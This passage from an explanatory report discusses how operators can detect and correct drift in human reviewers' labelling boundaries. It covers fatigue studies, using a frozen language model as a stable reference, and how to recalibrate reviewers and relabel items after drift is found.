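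In one cited study, 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so the false alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If reviewers' judgments vary as much during a day, an operator should schedule anchor items at similar times in each period, or an ordinary daily pattern could look like drift.

Mou and colleagues tested their method mostly with simulated experts. The version that tracked recent answers was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate at classifying everyday images than software that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed real annotators' answers. On chest X-rays, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, and on hate speech, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

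Most of the gain on everyday images came from the software learning when in a session the expert usually got worse. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. A slow change over months would not follow a pattern the software had already learned, so feedback would matter more.

The method also needs correct answers that follow a fixed standard, as the labels in the experiments did. Accuracy alone can't show whether mistakes come from a wider category or a narrower one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting fatigue than boundary drift.

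### A frozen language model as a reference

A language model whose weights and prompt stay the same cannot gradually adopt a review team's habits. Exam programmes considered using software in a similar way before modern language models existed. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated whether an automated essay scorer, e-rater, could help keep scores stable on the GRE, a US test for graduate admissions.

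A frozen model is more useful on new items, which have no old verdict, than on anchor items, where it adds little because the labels are already fixed. Suppose that in both January and June the model places 8% of a random sample in the category, while reviewers place 10% there in January and 13% in June. The gap has grown from 2 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that the reviewers' boundary may have moved.

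The size of the gap in January matters less than how the gap changes, because the model may never have applied the same boundary as the reviewers. A model learns a meaning for words such as "hateful" in training, and a written policy in its prompt may not fully replace that meaning. In Pinterest's tests, GPT-5 was stricter or more lenient than a human reviewer depending on the prompt. A model with a stable definition is useful for detecting change even if some of its labels are wrong.

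The gap can also grow because the model is out of date. If users invent a coded insult after the model's training ends, reviewers may recognise it while the model does not. If the new disagreements mostly involve new expressions, this is probably the cause. If reviewers also say yes more often to old borderline anchors, drift is more likely.

To keep the model fixed, the operator needs a copy that the provider cannot change or withdraw, and should have it judge one item per prompt. Reviewers should not see the model's verdicts, because their own judgments could shift towards them, as in the face experiment, and hide the difference the operator is trying to measure.

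### After a test finds drift

The operator first has to decide whether the old boundary or the new one is better. If later events cannot show which is better, as with hate speech, the people responsible for the policy have to choose, preferably after looking at the items whose labels changed.

If the old boundary is better, the operator can recalibrate the reviewers by discussing those items with them and giving balanced feedback on examples with known answers. These examples should be separate from the anchors used for testing, because reviewers may otherwise learn the anchors' answers without changing where they draw the boundary for other items.

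Recalibrating reviewers does not correct the verdicts they have already given. The anchor results show roughly when the shift began, and fresh reviewers can relabel borderline items from that date onwards. Clear cases will seldom need relabelling. If relabelling costs too much, engineers can leave borderline items from the affected months out of the training data, although the classifier then learns less about recent content. Exam programmes sometimes face a similar choice. According to Donoghue and Sgammato, they may have to treat a question used in two years as two different questions, or drop it from the second year's results.

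Sometimes the new boundary is better, for example because reviewers have learned to recognise abuse they used to miss. The operator can then adopt it openly by writing it into the policy with an effective date, and specialists would relabel the anchors and older training items to match. The operator should also measure at least one period under both rules. In the earlier example of a platform where violations had halved, the operator would publish two figures for the second year, 0.05% of views under the old standard and 0.08% under the new one. Readers could then compare the first figure with the previous year's 0.10% and use the second as the starting point for later years.
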